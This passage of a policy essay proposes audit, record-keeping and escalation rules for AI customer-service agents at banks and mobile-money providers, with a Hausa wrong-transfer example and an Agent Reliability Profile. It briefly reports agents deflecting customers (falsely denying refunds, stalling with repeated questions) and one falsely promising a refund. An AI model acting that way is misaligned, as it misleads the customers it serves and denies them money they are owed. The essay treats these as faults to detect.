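The strongest argument against a minimum is that operators may drop the languages in which their agents don't meet it. Hausa speakers would then be left with a poor English service or none, which could be worse than a mediocre one in Hausa. To prevent this, the rule could require an operator to connect customers to a human adviser in any language that it advertises or that a large share of its customers speak. It could also set a lower minimum for taking complaints than for sending money, since errors in complaints are easier to catch.

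### Instructions and records

An operator may restrict what its AI agent handles. For example, the agent may say, "I can't deal with refunds, so I'm connecting you to someone who can." Telling a customer "We don't give refunds" is deflection if she may be entitled to one, and so is repeatedly asking her for details the bank already has, until she hangs up.

An auditor should read the system prompt and the targets for the staff who manage the AI agent. A target of 95% containment could push those staff towards deflecting customers, even if nobody writes an instruction to do so. The auditor should also run the same 200 claims with a neutral system prompt. If the agent registers 198 under the neutral prompt and 150 under the operator's, something in the operator's prompt is discouraging customers. If both numbers are low, the fault may lie in the model or its training. The operator's main cost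 is paying claims it already owed.

Complete records make the other seven requirements enforceable. For a phone call, the record should include the audio, the transcript, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool call and its result, and the reply the customer heard. If one record in 20 were incomplete, a random sample of 50 would include at least one incomplete record about 92% of the time.

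Storing call recordings is cheap. A five-minute call at ordinary phone quality takes up about 0.6 megabytes, so 100,000 calls would add about 60 gigabytes a month. Protecting the recordings costs more because they contain names, phone numbers and sometimes a PIN spoken by the customer. The operator should remove PINs from the recordings and limit who can listen to them.

The operator should also report to the regulator when the same fault affects many customers or moves money without permission. A regulator can't expect the model to do this, since OpenAI, for example, tells its models not to act as whistleblowers.

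### Stating the results as an Agent Reliability Profile

Operators could each run these tests differently and publish figures that nobody can compare. To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues proposed the Agent Reliability Profile, a standard form for each AI agent in use, and published it as a draft for comment in September 2026. Hsu is a former acting head of one of the main US bank regulators, and he and several co-authors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks.

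A Profile makes a limited claim, that an AI agent works reliably under stated conditions. Four descriptions set the conditions:

- how much the agent does without a person's approval, on a scale from T0 (it only makes suggestions) to T4 (it acts with no approval at the time)
- where it works, including the task, the customers and the country
- which of 12 classes of action it may take, and which it may not
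- which controls surround it

The Profile also lists "floors", pass-or-fail conditions that good results elsewhere can't offset. The eight requirements would fit well as floors. An AI agent that resolved 99% of routine questions but moved money above the limit would fail.

At Level 1, the institution describes the agent from its own documents and settings. It tests the agent itself at Level 2, and an independent assessor does so at Level 3. A Profile can have different levels for its four descriptions, but its headline level is the lowest of them:

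headline level = min(autonomy, domain, actions, controls)

If an independent assessor has tested the controls but the bank has only described the agent's autonomy, the headline rating is Level 1, so a strong test in one area can't make up for a missing test in another. To compare agents across banks, an assessor would have to run them all in a shared test environment with hidden scenarios.

A Profile expires after a set period or when something important changes. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, an AI agent investigates problem payments but is not allowed to move money or contact customers. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has tested the agent again. Such a rule would be useful for services like UPI Help, whose published scores apply to one model with one set of instructions.

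The 12 classes of action also fit customer service well. Hsu and colleagues rate a hold as partly reversible and a message to a customer as hard to reverse. The tailor lost compensation because the AI agent falsely promised her a refund, although the promise itself moved no money.

However, the scale for autonomy leaves a gap. At T2, a person approves every important action, and most of the paper's examples involve employees. A bank might claim T2 because its customers press "yes" before each payment. Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3, a more autonomous tier, if the records showed that people approved without looking. A customer who can't read the screen may have little choice but to approve blindly, so her approval shouldn't count as human oversight.

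Consumer protection and fairness are outside the Profile's scope, so an AI agent could have an excellent Profile even if customers wait an hour to reach a human. The draft's 52 suggested uses include complaints and dispute resolution, but not mobile money or cash agents. Nobody has yet shown that two banks would describe the same AI agent in the same way, and the rules for choosing independent assessors are still undecided. An employee of Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, co-wrote the draft. Regulators could adopt the form now for record-keeping, but they shouldn't treat a Level 1 or Level 2 Profile as independent proof.

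### One mistaken transfer in Hausa

Suppose a grain seller in Kano, in northern Nigeria, sends 15,000 naira to a wrong number at nine in the evening. She calls her mobile-money company and says in Hausa that she sent "dubu sha biyar", fifteen thousand. The speech software misses the word "sha" and transcribes the amount as "dubu biyar", five thousand. This kind of error is quite likely, because even the best system in the earlier comparison got more than a quarter of Hausa words wrong.

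A badly designed AI agent would search for a payment of 5,000 naira, find none and tell the customer that no such payment exists. An agent that met the requirements would list her recent payments and find one of 15,000 naira made six minutes earlier. It would read out the recipient's name and the amount in Hausa, giving the amount one digit at a time, and ask her to press 1 if this was the payment.

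When she presses 1, the agent places a hold on the payment. The payment system lets it hold only that payment, for no more than 24 hours, which limits the harm from an error or a false claim. The agent tells her that the money is on hold but she doesn't have it back yet. It reads out a short case number and texts it to her so that someone she trusts can read it to her later.

A human adviser who speaks Hausa has to take over within ten minutes. The company does not meet this requirement if the only adviser on duty speaks only English, however quickly he answers. The Hausa-speaking adviser contacts the recipient, who may agree to return the money or may say that the grain seller owed it to him. The company keeps the recording so that its engineers can find the missing "sha" and a regulator can check what the agent told the grain seller.

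If the recipient's account is with another company, the AI agent can only ask that company for a hold, and it has to tell the customer so. The record should show when the request went out and when the other company acted on it. Otherwise each company could blame the other for a delay.

The company's Profile might contain the following:

| Part of the Profile | Entry for the Kano company |
|---|---|
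| Autonomy | T3: handles the report and asks for a human when it is unsure or a dispute arises |
| Where it works | Wrong-number payments by customers in Nigeria, by phone, in Hausa and English |
| Permitted | Look up the caller's payments, open a case, place a 24-hour hold, report the status |
| Prohibited | Send or return money, reject a claim, change a PIN or phone number |
| Controls | Limits on holds, approved status sentences, full recordings, human advisers at all hours |
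| What voids it | A new model or speech system, a new language, a new tool |

A caller who spoke Kanuri, another language of northern Nigeria, would be outside these conditions. The AI agent should recognise this and connect her to a human adviser instead of guessing.

The company should test whole calls as well as their separate parts. If a call has eight steps that each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all eight will work in only about 66% of calls.

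### Staff, small providers and long queues

Companies may object that they can't afford human advisers at all hours. Keeping one adviser available for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people if each spends 35 hours a week on calls. If each person costs $400 a month (an invented figure), the total is $2,000 a month.

A provider with 100,000 active accounts would earn about $175,000 a month at the GSMA survey's average of $1.75 per account. The seat would cost a little over 1% of that revenue, or about 2% if pay and other costs were twice as high. One seat should also be enough to handle wrong-number payments. M-PESA receives about one reversal request a year for every 25 monthly customers. At that rate, this provider would receive about 11 a day, which would take less than two hours at ten minutes each. Fraud cases would add to this, and calls may bunch together on market days.

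For a provider with 10,000 accounts, the same seat would cost more than 11% of revenue and handle about one wrong-number payment a day. The objection is much stronger for a provider this small, which might well withdraw its AI agent or even leave the market. But ten such providers could share one emergency desk, and each would pay about 1% of revenue. The shared advisers would need the power to place holds for all ten providers, so the desk would need strict access controls.

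Regulators could reduce the other costs for small providers. A chatbot that can't act on an account doesn't need spending limits or read-backs, and a supplier could run most of the language tests once for all the companies that use its software. Customers of every provider, large or small, should get a case number and access to a human, because losing 15,000 naira hurts the grain seller just as much if her provider is small.

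A third objection is that easy escalation would overwhelm human advisers, and it could. If calls arrive at random and last ten minutes on average, callers to a single adviser wait about ten minutes on average when the adviser is busy half the time, and 40 minutes when the adviser is busy 80% of the time. A modest rise in calls about balances could therefore make people in an emergency wait much longer.

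Larger teams answer callers much sooner. The same standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about two minutes when ten advisers share one queue and are each busy 80% of the time. This is another reason for small providers to pool their staff.

The operator can also keep emergencies separate from other requests. In the containment example, the 5,000 emergencies would take about 830 hours a month, or the work of six advisers who each spend 140 hours on calls. If another 15,000 customers asked for a human about less urgent matters, the bank would need about 18 more advisers. It could call these customers back the next day without endangering anyone's money.

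A good AI agent makes it cheaper to escalate cases to human advisers. If it gives the adviser the payment record and a summary, and this cuts the average call from ten minutes to seven, the same staff can handle about 43% more cases. An operator that spent some of its savings from automation on the emergency line could still save money overall.
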